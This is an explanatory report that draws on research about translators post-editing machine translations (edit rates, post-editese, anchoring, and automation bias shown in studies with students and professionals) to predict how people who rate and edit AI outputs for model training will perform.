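# What translators' experience of correcting machine drafts predicts for the people who rate and edit AI outputs

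## Correcting translations and giving feedback to AI models: the two kinds of work

Post-editing is the correction of a machine translation by a person. Over the past two decades it has become an ordinary part of many professional translators' work. Companies that build AI models now pay people to do somewhat similar work. These people compare, rate and edit the models' outputs, and the companies use their judgments to train or test the models. "Feedback worker" here covers annotators, raters, labellers and AI trainers.

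In both jobs, a person reads machine-written text and must decide what is wrong with it. Translation researchers have had about twenty years to measure how this work affects the finished text and the translator's attention, effort, pay and working life. Research on feedback workers is newer and more limited. The translation evidence may help predict how good the feedback is and how the people who give it fare, but only as far as the two jobs are alike. One difference is that a translator's correction goes to a client who reads the text, while a feedback worker's goes into a training set, where it can affect outputs the worker will never see.

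### Post-editing in practice

A translator usually works in a program that splits the document into segments, most of them single sentences, with the source text in one column and the translation in the other. In post-editing, the second column already contains a draft, which is the machine output that the translator has to correct. The translator reads the source and the draft, corrects the draft or deletes it and starts again, then confirms the segment and goes on to the next.

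The segments a translator works on can come from different sources. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (Biel, 2026) describes workflows that combine machine translation, large language models (the text generators behind chatbots) and translation memories (databases of earlier translations). Biel reports that translators in public institutions rely mainly on translation memories when they check earlier solutions, and post-edit machine output selectively, particularly when the document is legally binding. These translators use the machine as a source of suggestions, and a good part of their text may not have started as a machine draft.

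The client's brief sets how much the translator should correct, usually through either light or full post-editing. Light post-editing aims for a text that is understandable and accurate in meaning, even if it sounds clumsy. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translation. If a draft sentence has the right meaning but an awkward word order, the translator should fix it only under a full brief. Under either brief, clients normally ask translators to keep whatever is usable in the draft, so a lot of machine wording in the final text may simply mean that the translator followed instructions.

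In practice the briefs can overlap, because clients expect the work of a full brief on a reduced budget. Biel writes that clients tend to ask for post-editing because it is faster and cheaper, but still expect the quality of human translation.

The drafts have also changed. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, date the arrival of neural machine translation, which learns from large collections of example texts, to 2016 and the arrival of generative AI tools to 2022. In a 2025 survey by Mao and Zheng, reported by Biel, half of the translators found generative AI's output easier to revise than neural machine translation's. All 268 respondents already used generative AI, so they may have liked it more than most translators do. Still, a 2012 finding about post-editing concerns a rather different kind of draft from those translators correct today.

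### How common post-editing has become

The main ongoing record for Europe is the European Language Industry Survey, which translation companies' associations, universities and the European Commission's language-industry group help to organise. According to Biel's summary of the 2026 edition, the market is under pressure because clients use raw machine translation, with no human correction, for routine content and tend to demand post-editing where they still need a person. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), from the Chartered Institute of Linguists, a British professional body, quotes the same survey on a gradual move away from "pure production" towards a wider range of language services. Post-editing is therefore replacing some translation from scratch, but is also losing some work to machine output that nobody checks.

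The survey's figures are for the use of machine translation, a slightly different quantity. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), both companies and independent professionals reported using it for more than half of their professional translation work. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* traces the rise across editions of the survey, from above 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and above 50% in 2025. The 2025 edition had 1,322 participants, 654 of them independent professionals. ELIS Research warns that the answers reflect opinion and market mood as well as fact. The sample also leans towards small and medium-sized firms.

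A translator can use machine translation without post-editing it, for example by glancing at a suggestion and then writing something else. Surveys of post-editing itself give lower numbers. A 2025 survey of British translators by Sakamoto and colleagues, cited by Bowker and Rodrigues, found that post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average. It was less than a quarter of the work for almost two-thirds of respondents and more than half for close to one-fifth. In France, 57% of respondents to a 2022 survey refused post-editing work altogether.

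Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Of the 187 who answered the question, more agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing or revision. Most were experienced, and nearly half had spent more than twenty years in the profession, so they could compare their current work with a long period before it. RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025* cites a market report by Slator, a research firm, in which 84% of language service companies had clients ask for human editing of AI-generated content within a year. RWS sells such services, but the figure fits what translators report. Post-editing is now common. It is still a minority of the typical British translator's work, though some people do little else.

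### The edit rate

The standard measure of how much a translator changed a draft is the edit rate, called HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate) in the research literature. It is the number of edits needed to turn the draft into the corrected text, divided by the number of words in the corrected text. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words.

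Suppose the draft reads: "The tenant can return all keys to the owner within ten days of the end of this lease agreement." The translator changes "can" to "must" and "owner" to "landlord", and inserts "working" before "days". The corrected sentence has 20 words and the translator made 3 edits, so the edit rate is 3/20 = 0.15. Many studies multiply the rate by 100, which gives 15 here.

The measure counts edits without considering their importance. Changing "can" to "must" adds as much to the score as changing "owner" to "landlord", although the first turns a permission into a duty and the second mostly tidies the terminology. A low rate can mean that the draft was good, that the translator was asked to edit lightly, or that the translator missed something.

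How much depends on the editor is visible in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which compared translators with specialists in natural language processing as they corrected machine-translated abstracts. The translators' average edit rate was 8.0, and the specialists' was more than 10 points higher. The study takes the low scores as a sign of good drafts and suggests that the gap could reflect how each group understands the task, because people from the translation community tend to follow established post-editing guidelines. The gap makes the first inference less secure than it looks. If training and habit can more than double the rate, 8.0 is in part a fact about translators. (The two averages may also rest on partly different abstracts.)

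An edit rate compares the machine draft with the final text and omits any changes made in between. A translator who tries four versions of a phrase and then restores the draft has an edit rate of zero. For that reason *QE4PE* (2025), a study of professional post-editors, used a purpose-built online editor that logged their changes in real time. Some post-editors worked with highlights on passages that were likely to be wrong. Annotators later marked the errors they found in a subset of the drafts and the corrected versions, so those drafts were both corrected and judged.

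### What feedback workers do

In a feedback task called preference comparison, the worker sees a prompt, such as a user's question, and two or more outputs, then says which is best and, in many versions, how much better it is. In scoring, the worker sees one output and gives it a number, either for overall quality or for separate qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

Marking errors takes longer, because the worker has to find exactly where each one is. Translation researchers have defined this task in more detail than most. The protocols in *QE4PE* are MQM (multidimensional quality metrics) and ESA (error span annotation). Under MQM, the evaluator marks each error span, the stretch of text that is wrong, and gives it a type, such as omission or mistranslation, and a severity. Under ESA, the evaluator labels each error span minor or major, without giving a type, and adds an overall score.

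In any of these tasks, a program may also propose a label, a score or a set of error marks first, which the worker then accepts, changes or removes. These pre-filled suggestions save time when they are right. The highlights in *QE4PE* are similar in that they show the person correcting the text where a program predicts errors.

In the last task, the worker edits a model's output to improve it, and the edited response then serves as an example for the model. This is very nearly post-editing, except that the draft may be an essay, medical advice or a computer program, and there is often no source text to check it against. Feedback workers also write some answers from the prompt alone, as a translator without a machine draft works from the source.

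Developers usually use such judgments to change a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first collect preference comparisons and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to score responses. In the common formulation, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B), through the function 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the workers' choices. The main model then produces many new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the main model more likely to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version. Edited responses can be used earlier, as texts for the model to imitate,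 or as the preferred responses in comparisons. Either way, the model learns from regularities in the judgments. Random slips by individual workers tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a habit that most workers share does not. Biel mentions one version of this worry, that feedback training may bring political, cultural or institutional biases into a model.

### Which tasks people still do

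For OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), about 40 contractors wrote answers from scratch and ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. AI feedback and automatic checks have since taken over part of the judging. In AI feedback, a model compares the outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) used it to judge which responses were less harmful according to a list of written principles, and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Automatic checks work where a program can test the answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its R1 model in 2025 largely with rules that checked its final answers to mathematical problems against known results, or ran its code against tests.

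DeepSeek still had human annotators clean up some of the model's own reasoning, which then served as training examples. This was essentially post-editing. Human judgment played a larger role for open-ended requests, which have no answer key. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which contains more than 40,000 human preference comparisons covering general questions, science, programming and several languages. In related work the same year, Nvidia paid people to comment on responses and to edit them in line with the comments.

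The share of feedback that comes from people is uncertain because developers seldom publish it, but the direction of change is clearer. Machines have replaced people most where answers are easy to verify, which leaves people with more of the cases that call for taste or specialist knowledge. That probably makes the remaining work more like a translator's than the quick labelling of earlier years was.

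### Translation companies that sell annotation

The two industries overlap, and did so before chatbots became popular. In 2020 the Canadian firm Telus International agreed to buy the data-annotation business of Lionbridge, a large translation company. Other translation companies now run such businesses under separate brand names: RWS has TrainAI, TransPerfect has DataForce and Welocalize has Welo Data. Translated, an Italian translation firm, supplied the annotators for the multilingual part of Nvidia's comparisons.

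People in the trade treat feedback work for AI models as a separate line of business. Nimdzi, a market research firm, includes sector analyses of both "Data-for-AI" and machine translation in its ranking of the largest language companies. In a discussion of the 2025 survey published by ELIA, an association of European language companies, one participant listed "training AI" alongside post-editing as work clients need linguists for. Companies that sell both services may use different people for each, so this evidence doesn't show how many professional translators have moved into feedback work.

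### Which tasks begin from a draft

Nearly every feedback task involves a draft, in that the worker has machine output to judge. The task resembles post-editing more closely when the machine has also supplied a first version of what the worker must hand in, as it does when a post-editor corrects a machine translation. A worker who compares two outputs must hand in a choice between them, and normally nobody has made that choice beforehand.

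| Task | Machine output to judge or correct | Machine-made first version of the worker's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editing a translation | Yes | Yes, the draft translation |
| Writing an edited response | Yes | Yes, the draft response |
| Checking pre-filled suggestions | Yes | Yes, the suggested label, score or error marks |
| Marking errors, with nothing pre-filled | Yes | No |
| Scoring, with nothing pre-filled | Yes | No |
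| Preference comparison | Yes, two or more outputs | No |
| Writing a response from scratch | No | No |

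## Anchoring: how a machine draft shapes the translator's text

When a worker starts from a machine's answer, that answer can influence the worker's own, even if the worker is free to depart from it. Psychologists call this effect of a first value or version on a later judgment anchoring. Translation researchers have looked for it by comparing post-edited texts with translations written from scratch.

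### Anchoring, priming and agreement

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes how people estimate an unknown number by starting from a number at hand and adjusting it, usually by too little. In one demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 for people who started from 10 and 45 for those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

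Priming is a related effect in which seeing a word or sentence structure makes it come to mind more easily afterwards. It concerns which options occur to someone at all, rather than how far they move from a starting point, as in anchoring.

Suppose a draft reads "The committee held a meeting in order to discuss the budget", and a translator working from scratch would have written "The committee met to discuss the budget." Both are accurate. As a post-editor, the same translator shortens the draft to "The committee held a meeting to discuss the budget." The translator could have arrived at this sentence in three ways. They may have improved the draft a little and stopped there, which would be anchoring. They may not have thought of "met" because "held a meeting" was already on the screen, which would be priming. Or they may have thought of both and decided that the draft's wording was just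 as good, which would be agreement.

Tversky and Kahneman could rule out that people simply agreed with the wheel's number, because it was random and nobody had a reason to trust it. A machine draft is usually a sensible translation that the client wants the translator to use, so machine wording in a post-edited text is weak evidence of anchoring. The evidence would be stronger if the text had come out differently with another equally good draft, or with no draft.

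### An experiment with and without drafts

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, compared translating from scratch with correcting a machine draft. They hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. All of them translated the same 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, on subjects including the 1896 Olympics and schizophrenia. The researchers randomly chose which sentences came with a Google Translate draft, which the translator could submit, change or delete. For the other sentences, the text box was empty.

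To test for priming, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn each machine draft into the finished translations. In all three languages, translations by post-editors, who had seen the draft, were closer to it than translations by people who had not. The post-editors still wrote much new text, and several said they had pasted the draft elsewhere for reference and used only parts of it.

One of their examples shows how a correction can leave most of a draft in place. The English text mentioned "loss of train of thought", and the French draft translated "train" as a railway train. The post-editor replaced this with the French idiom "fil de la pensée" (thread of thought) and corrected a singular subject and verb to the plural. The rest of the clause was unchanged and kept the English word order. The result is acceptable French, but a translator working without a draft could easily have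 begun the sentence differently.

Green and colleagues then paid crowd workers to compare the translations in pairs. The workers ranked the post-edited versions higher in all three languages, with the weakest result for German. They saw isolated sentences beside a reference translation, so their rankings are weak evidence of how a whole document would read. The translators also worked without a view of the full document and could not return to a sentence after submitting it, which may have made the unaided versions in particular worse. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that anchoring must do harm, because a decent draft can keep a translator from making mistakes as well as from finding better wording.

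### Measuring post-editese

If drafts influence translators in a consistent direction, a large collection of post-edited texts should differ from one of human translations. Researchers use the term "post-editese" for the measurable traces that the draft leaves. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for these traces in three existing collections of news and subtitles, which allowed six comparisons between post-edited, human and raw machine translations.

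His first measure was the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. A machine draft might read "an important meeting about an important law with important effects", which has 7 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.7. A human translator might write "a crucial meeting about an important law with major effects", in which all 10 words are different and the ratio is 1.0. A post-editor who changes only the opening of the machine draft to "a crucial meeting" gets 9 different words out of 10, or 0.9.

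Machine translation tends to have a low ratio because it favors the most likely word. If human translators use "important" for a certain foreign word six times out of ten and other words the rest of the time, a system that always picks the most likely option will use "important" every time. Toral expected post-editors to restore some of this variety, but not all.

The human translations had ratios between 0.14 and 0.31, much lower than in the example, because long texts repeat many words. The ratio is therefore only useful for comparing texts of similar length. The table shows how far the other versions fell below the human translation of the same material.

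| Languages | Text | Post-edited | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | News | 2.1% lower | 2.9% lower |
| English to German | News | 1.8% lower | 3.6% lower |
| Spanish to German | News | 1.3% lower | 5.9% lower |
| English to German | Subtitles | 3.9% lower | 10.9% lower |
| English to French | Subtitles | 1.2% lower | 6.0% lower |
| Chinese to English | News | 4.8% lower | 7.0% lower |

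The post-edited texts lay between the human and the machine versions every time, although the gap between post-edited and human texts was not statistically significant for Spanish to German. The differences are small. Where a human translation contained 1,000 different words, a post-edited one of the same length would have contained between 952 and 988. Post-editors made up from about 30% of the machine's shortfall for German to English to about 80% for English to French.

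Toral then looked for interference, meaning features of the source language that survive in the translation. To compare sentence lengths, he divided the difference in characters between a source sentence and its translation by the length of the source, so a 100-character sentence with a 120-character translation scores 0.2. In the news texts, post-edited sentences stayed closer to the source's length than human translations did, with scores 25% to 39% lower for the European languages and 10% lower for Chinese to English. In the subtitles, the scores differed little for translations into German, and for those into French the human translations were closer to the source's length.

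To compare word order, he replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and measured how well the sequence fitted typical sequences in the source and target languages. Most adjectives come before the noun in English and after it in French, so a French text with too many adjectives in front looks slightly English. In all six comparisons, the post-edited texts leaned more towards the source language than the human translations did. Raw machine output leaned further in five of the six. The exception was Chinese to English, where the raw output came from a better system than the one that produced the drafts for post-editing.

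The machine draft can't fully explain one further measure, the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Post-edited texts had a smaller share than human translations, but in half of the comparisons their share was also smaller than that of the raw machine output.

Toral points out two flaws in the data. For the European news texts, the human translators worked from Czech originals, while the machines translated the German, English or Spanish versions. The human translators therefore had no reason to follow the length or word order of those versions, and the largest interference effects appear in these texts. For the subtitles, professionals did the post-editing but volunteers did much of the human translation. Only the Chinese-to-English collection used professionals for both translation and post-editing and had a source text in its original language. It had the largest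 vocabulary gap of the six collections and fairly modest interference, so the vocabulary finding looks more secure than the interference finding, though it then rests mainly on one collection.

A narrower vocabulary is sometimes appropriate. A lease, for example, should call the landlord "landlord" on every page. Toral accepts that variety and consistency can conflict, especially in technical translation, but none of the texts he studied were technical.

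### Why readers may not notice

Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), in *Translationese and Post-editese*, looked for the same phenomenon two years earlier and found no proof of it. They used newspaper articles of about 150 words, which 13 professional translators and 10 students had either post-edited or translated from English into Dutch. They chose the versions with the fewest errors and showed them in pairs to 174 people, most of them translation students, who had to mark any text they thought was post-edited. The participants labelled 697 of 1,392 texts correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing.

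A computer program did no better. The researchers trained it on 55 features of the texts, including vocabulary, sentence structure and linking words. Their best version classified 68% of texts correctly during development, but only 7 of the 16 texts set aside for the final test. They warn that the dataset was small.

These results conflict less with Toral's than they seem to. A 150-word article has perhaps 100 different words, so a vocabulary gap of 1% to 5% is only one to five words. Readers can't be expected to notice that in a single article, and 16 test texts are too few to show whether a program can. The participants also changed the drafts heavily, with an average edit rate of about 52, compared with 8.0 for the translators who corrected abstracts. The texts and languages differ, but a post-editor who changes little leaves more of the machine's wording in place, and may also leave more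 of the patterns typical of machine translation.

Other research has been divided, and Castilho, Resende and Mitkov already described the results as mixed in *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?* (2019). *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (2022) used real English to French jobs and found that the post-edited translations had a poorer vocabulary and less varied solutions. Real jobs are in some ways more convincing than an exercise, but the two groups came from different source texts, and clients may send their plainer documents for post-editing.

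There is also evidence that machine drafts make translators' work more alike. Toral cites a 2017 study by Carl and Schaeffer in which several professionals worked on the same texts. The post-edited versions were more literal and had less varied vocabulary than the translations written from scratch. This matters when someone wants several independent opinions of the same text, because people who began with the same draft are not fully independent.

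### What error counts miss

Most comparisons of post-editing with human translation count errors, and post-editing usually does at least as well. But texts with similar error counts can have different kinds of errors. *A translation robot for each translator?* (Daems, 2016) reports that in the experiments behind the Dutch articles, overall quality was comparable, but post-edited texts were somewhat more accurate and human translations followed the norms of Dutch better.

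Readers of an English software manual in German translation made a similar distinction in a 2009 study by Fiederer and O'Brien. They rated the post-edited version higher for accuracy and the human version higher for style, and chose the human translation as their favourite 63% of the time. The results of a Canadian study of library information for Spanish-speaking immigrants are harder to interpret. There, 42% of choices went to the human translation, 24% to a fully post-edited one, 25% to a lightly post-edited one and 9% to raw machine output. Daems and colleagues compare the 42% with the 24% and see a preference for human translation. Toral combines the two post-edited versions, gets 49%, and sees no clear preference. Because post-editing had two entries and human translation only one, the figures don't establish whether readers preferred human translation to post-editing.

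Correct but predictable solutions do the most harm in literary translation. For *Creativity in Translation* (2022), Guerberof-Arenas and Toral had professionals translate a Kurt Vonnegut story into Catalan and Dutch, with and without a machine draft. They counted a solution as creative only if it was both novel and acceptable. Reviewers scored the unaided translations highest, the post-edited ones lower and the raw machine output lowest. The researchers concluded that the drafts had constrained the translators.

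It is less certain whether readers feel the loss. In an earlier experiment by Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 88 people each read one of three Catalan versions of another story. The human translation again scored highest for creativity, but readers' engagement and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the human and post-edited versions, while raw machine output did worse. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers still prefer human translations, but this finding is about AI translation and may not apply once a professional has revised it.

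An error count also leaves out emotional tone. In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) compared the published Italian translation of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* with the output of three large language models and with versions that professional literary translators had post-edited. They used a lexicon to identify which words carried emotional associations and how strong these were.

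Post-editing brought the number of emotion words closer to that of the published translation. The draft from Mistral, the weakest of the three models, had 636 such words, compared with 731 after post-editing and 738 in the published translation. But in the 20 sentences where the published translation was most intense, the post-edited versions came close to that intensity in only 4 to 8. For Mistral, the number fell from 6 before post-editing to 4 after it. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators with a poor draft had to focus on accuracy and fluency, which left little attention for tone.

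That explanation is plausible, but the test is weak. The sentences were chosen because one translation was unusually intense, so any other version, including a second human translation, would tend to be milder. The paper's percentages also fit a total of 13 sentences better than the stated 20. Nobody asked readers whether they noticed a difference. The count of emotion words is better evidence, and it suggests that post-editors can restore much of what a draft lacks.

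### Looking for the anchor itself

In *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, Litwin (2025) set out to study anchoring in translation directly, though without machine drafts. Over four years, 94 Polish students translated the same tourist text about Rhodes from English. The English was a clumsy translation from Greek. It said that "one can determine the ruins" of a church, where the Greek meant that visitors could make them out. Litwin checked whether the students kept the ruins as something a visitor sees or made them the subject of the sentence, as in "the ruins emerge", and whether they kept the order of the English sentence.

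On each of these points, 66 of the 94 students followed the English. Litwin treats this as anchoring, but translators are supposed to follow the source to some extent, and it is normal to describe ruins as something one sees. No second group worked from a differently worded source, so it is impossible to say how many students would have made the same choices anyway. His statistical tests compared characters per word in the sentences that followed the English and those that departed from it, and the differences were not significant. The most suggestive detail is that students kept the awkward idea of a visitor "determining" ruins exactly as often as they kept the natural word order.

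Translators who work without a machine draft also have a starting point, the source text. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, review earlier research in which translators' revisions mostly moved away from a literal first version. Someone translating from scratch may therefore start close to the source wording and gradually move away from it. A post-editor has to move away from both the source and the draft, which is usually literal as well. Across 54 target languages, Marmonier and colleagues found that human translations were less literal than the output of all eight systems they tested, but that recent large language models had narrowed the gap considerably. Toral's drafts came from systems of roughly 2010 to 2018, so a good current draft probably causes less interference than he measured.

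The closest parallel to the wheel of fortune experiment is a comparison within Toral's figures. For the European languages, post-editors corrected drafts of the same source texts from systems based on hand-written rules, phrase statistics or neural networks, which allows five comparisons between two kinds of draft. In all five, the kind of system whose raw output had the narrower vocabulary also led to post-edited texts with the narrower vocabulary, by 0.7 to 2 percentage points. The post-edited text therefore depended partly on which kind of system produced the draft. These comparisons do not use human translations, so the Czech originals and the volunteer translators do not affect them.

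It is unclear how much of this was anchoring or priming and how much was following instructions. The post-editors in these five cases were asked to edit lightly, and may have kept wording they would otherwise have changed. The instructions probably do not explain everything, because the Chinese to English translators were asked for a full edit and their texts had the largest vocabulary gap. A client can change the instructions, but telling translators to edit more freely will not help much if they never think of the alternatives. People who label data starting from a model's suggestion may also fail to think of alternatives.

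In the subtitles, the neural drafts needed fewer edits than the statistical ones, so they were better by the usual measure, but the texts that post-editors made from them had a narrower vocabulary. A reviewer going sentence by sentence would have had no reason to mark this down, because a post-edited text can keep the machine's choice of the most common correct word without containing an error.

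## Missed errors: why fluent drafts get less scrutiny

Some of the machine wording that survives post-editing is wrong. In the lease whose draft had "can" instead of "must" and "owner" instead of "landlord", a translator who leaves "owner" keeps an acceptable choice, and anchoring may be the reason, but leaving "can" lets an error stand.

### Automation bias

A translator may leave "can" in place because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss its errors, because it came from a machine that is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, as the translator who accepts "can" does. It can also lead them to overlook a problem the system failed to flag, as might happen if a translator's software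 highlights doubtful words but leaves "can" unmarked.

It is hard to prove that a translator missed an error because the draft was fluent, since the cause may also be haste or not knowing the right term. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, came closer to isolating the machine's influence by recording people's judgments before they saw its answer. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but at a rate of about 7%, experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing an incorrect one from the AI. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

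The same experiment measured anchoring separately. In the experts' final estimates, the AI's figure carried nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, whether or not the AI was right.

Translation studies usually don't include a version that the post-editor wrote before seeing the machine draft. Researchers can count the errors the post-editor left in, but without that comparison, automation bias is only one possible explanation for them.

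### Students who read the draft first

Volkart, Girletti and colleagues (2022), in *Source or Target First?*, gave 20 master's students in Geneva a magazine article of about 540 words and a draft translation by the program DeepL. Twelve students corrected a French draft and eight an Italian one, and all were asked to produce a text of publishable quality. A professor for each language had identified the errors, 52 in the French draft and 42 in the Italian. The students, who had taken a course on post-editing but had little practice, corrected half of the errors.

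The researchers tested whether it mattered which text the students read first. Their editing program showed either the source sentence or the draft, and students had to click a button to see the other. Each student edited half of the article in each order. When the source came first, they spent an average of 4.2 seconds on it before opening the draft, about as long as it takes to read a sentence. When the draft came first, they spent an average of 57.8 seconds on it before opening the source. Screen recordings showed that most had already begun looking things up or editing by then, and some had finished the whole sentence.

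The students corrected 50.5% of errors when the source came first and 50.0% when the draft did. The gap should have been larger, because a mistranslation that reads well can be noticed only by comparing it with the source. The order apparently didn't affect how many errors they caught, but seeing the source first did lead them to make slightly more optional changes to the machine's wording, roughly one extra for every 120 words. Changing the order may not produce a careful comparison, because a student can read the source for four seconds and then hardly consult it again.

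Half is also a rough figure, because only one professor per language decided what counted as an error. They applied the standards used for marking human translations, and another professor might have accepted some of these points.

### A more idiomatic draft

Those drafts dated from 2020. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, tested what happens when the draft sounds more natural. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union into French with two different prompts. One only asked for a translation. The other asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French expressions and no constructions copied from English. For example, the plain draft translated "emerge" as "émerger", and the idiomatic one used "voir le jour" (literally, "to see the day").

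Two experienced translators agreed on a list of errors in each draft. Twelve master's students, six for each draft, then had 110 minutes to do a full post-edit.

| | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Changes per student | About 36 | About 21 |
| Errors left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Errors corrected successfully | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The remaining errors are ones that students tried to correct without fully succeeding.

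One missed error shows why the idiomatic draft was hard to correct. The editorial mentioned a war that had "horrified European populations". The idiomatic draft said that the war had deeply shocked "les opinions publiques" (public opinion), omitting "European". Three of the six students failed to restore it. The French sentence sounds natural, so a reader would have to check the English to notice the omission.

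Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students trusted the fluent draft too much, or that sentences built differently from the English took more effort to compare. The students may also have grown bored and less alert because there was less to change. These explanations are plausible, but the remaining errors may also have been harder to notice. A French reader is more likely to notice a construction copied from English, which sounds wrong, than a missing adjective. If the second prompt removed mainly the errors that sound wrong, students would miss a larger share of the rest even if they were just as attentive.

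The sample is very small, with six students per draft and only one text, so the more careful students could have landed in the plain-draft group by chance. Averaged over the two annotators, individual students left 29% to 77% of the errors in the plain draft and 58% to 85% of those in the idiomatic one. Scourneau and De Faria Pires say their results don't allow any generalisation.

An earlier study supports the same conclusion, however. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019), Yamada repeated a 2014 experiment with the same source text, but used a draft from Google's neural system instead of its older statistical one. The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft, although they reported similar mental effort. Yamada suggests that the neural system's errors were harder to recognise because they were more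 like a human translator's.

### Highlighting errors for professionals

Professionals should do better than students, and a program that flags likely errors should help them further. *QE4PE* tested this with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch on biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Six prepared reference edits, 24 did the main post-editing, and 12 marked errors in a sample of the results.

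The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the drafts. They turned "no significant differences" into "significant differences", for example, and replaced the name of one enzyme with that of another. Each of the 24 editors then worked in one of four conditions, with three editors per condition in each language:

- no highlights;
- highlights on passages that at least two of three earlier editors had changed;
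- highlights from a program trained on human error marks;
- highlights where the translation system itself had been uncertain.

The editors without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors, while those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. The table also gives the number of major errors of any kind that remained in the annotated sample, averaged over the three editors in each group. Before editing, the Italian draft had 55 such errors and the Dutch draft had 39.

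| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier editors' changes | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained program | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| System's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

The last row is the most discouraging. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error, but the editors still left 40% of them uncorrected. Two of the six editors in that group restored the missing "no", compared with three of the six who had no highlights. Many highlights fell on text that was fine. Several editors complained about this, and one called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". The editors may have learned to ignore them.

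It is less clear that the gain came from marking the right words. The first two kinds of highlight covered less than two-thirds of the planted errors, yet editors who had them corrected as many errors as the group whose highlights covered every one. All the unaided editors missed one corrupted acronym, but about half of the group with highlights from earlier editors corrected it, although their highlights did not cover it. For the Dutch editors, the highlights did cover a similar error in the same segment. Highlights may make people more alert in general, or that group may have had more careful editors. Six people in each condition are too few to tell.

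The counts of major errors are mixed as well. In Italian, texts edited with uncertainty highlights had more than twice as many remaining errors as texts edited without highlights, but in Dutch they had fewer. Planted errors are useful because they are indisputably errors, but a gain on 13 of them is weak evidence of a gain on all the others.

Most of the editors said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The claim that the highlights had no influence is hard to reconcile with their edits. The Italian editors with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, 12% to 16% compared with 5%. The Dutch editors with highlights changed about a third less than those without, 9% to 11% compared with 14%, and concentrated their edits on the highlighted passages. The study suggests that cultural differences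 may have played a part. The three Italians without highlights may also have been unusually light editors, and the three Dutch editors without them unusually thorough, since the groups with highlights differed much less from each other.

Speed made no clear difference to quality. Some editors worked much faster than others in every condition, but the fast ones improved the drafts about as much as the slow ones. A checker who finishes quickly is therefore not necessarily careless.

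### When few edits mean a good draft

A post-editor who changes very little may have had very little to change. Two blind experiments support this objection.

*What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) describes an experiment in the language department of an insurance company. Ten in-house translators corrected translations of German documents into English, French or Italian. They believed that a machine had produced all of the translations, but professional translators had produced half of the segments. The editors' edit rate for the human segments, multiplied by 100, was 2.2 in English, 7.4 in French and 3.7 in Italian. For the machine segments it was 4.7, 8.0 and 3.8. In Italian they changed 27% of the human segments and 20% of the machine segments, a difference that could be due to chance. One editor complained that the machine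 had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had translated.

In the editors' judgment, then, the machine segments needed hardly more editing than a professional's work in two of the three languages. The system that produced them had been trained partly on the company's own material. The low edit rate doesn't show whether the editors checked carefully or carelessly, because nobody had listed the errors beforehand. The experiment also doesn't test automation bias, because the editors thought all of the text was machine output. To test that, the researchers would have had to present the same segments to some people as human work and to others as machine work.

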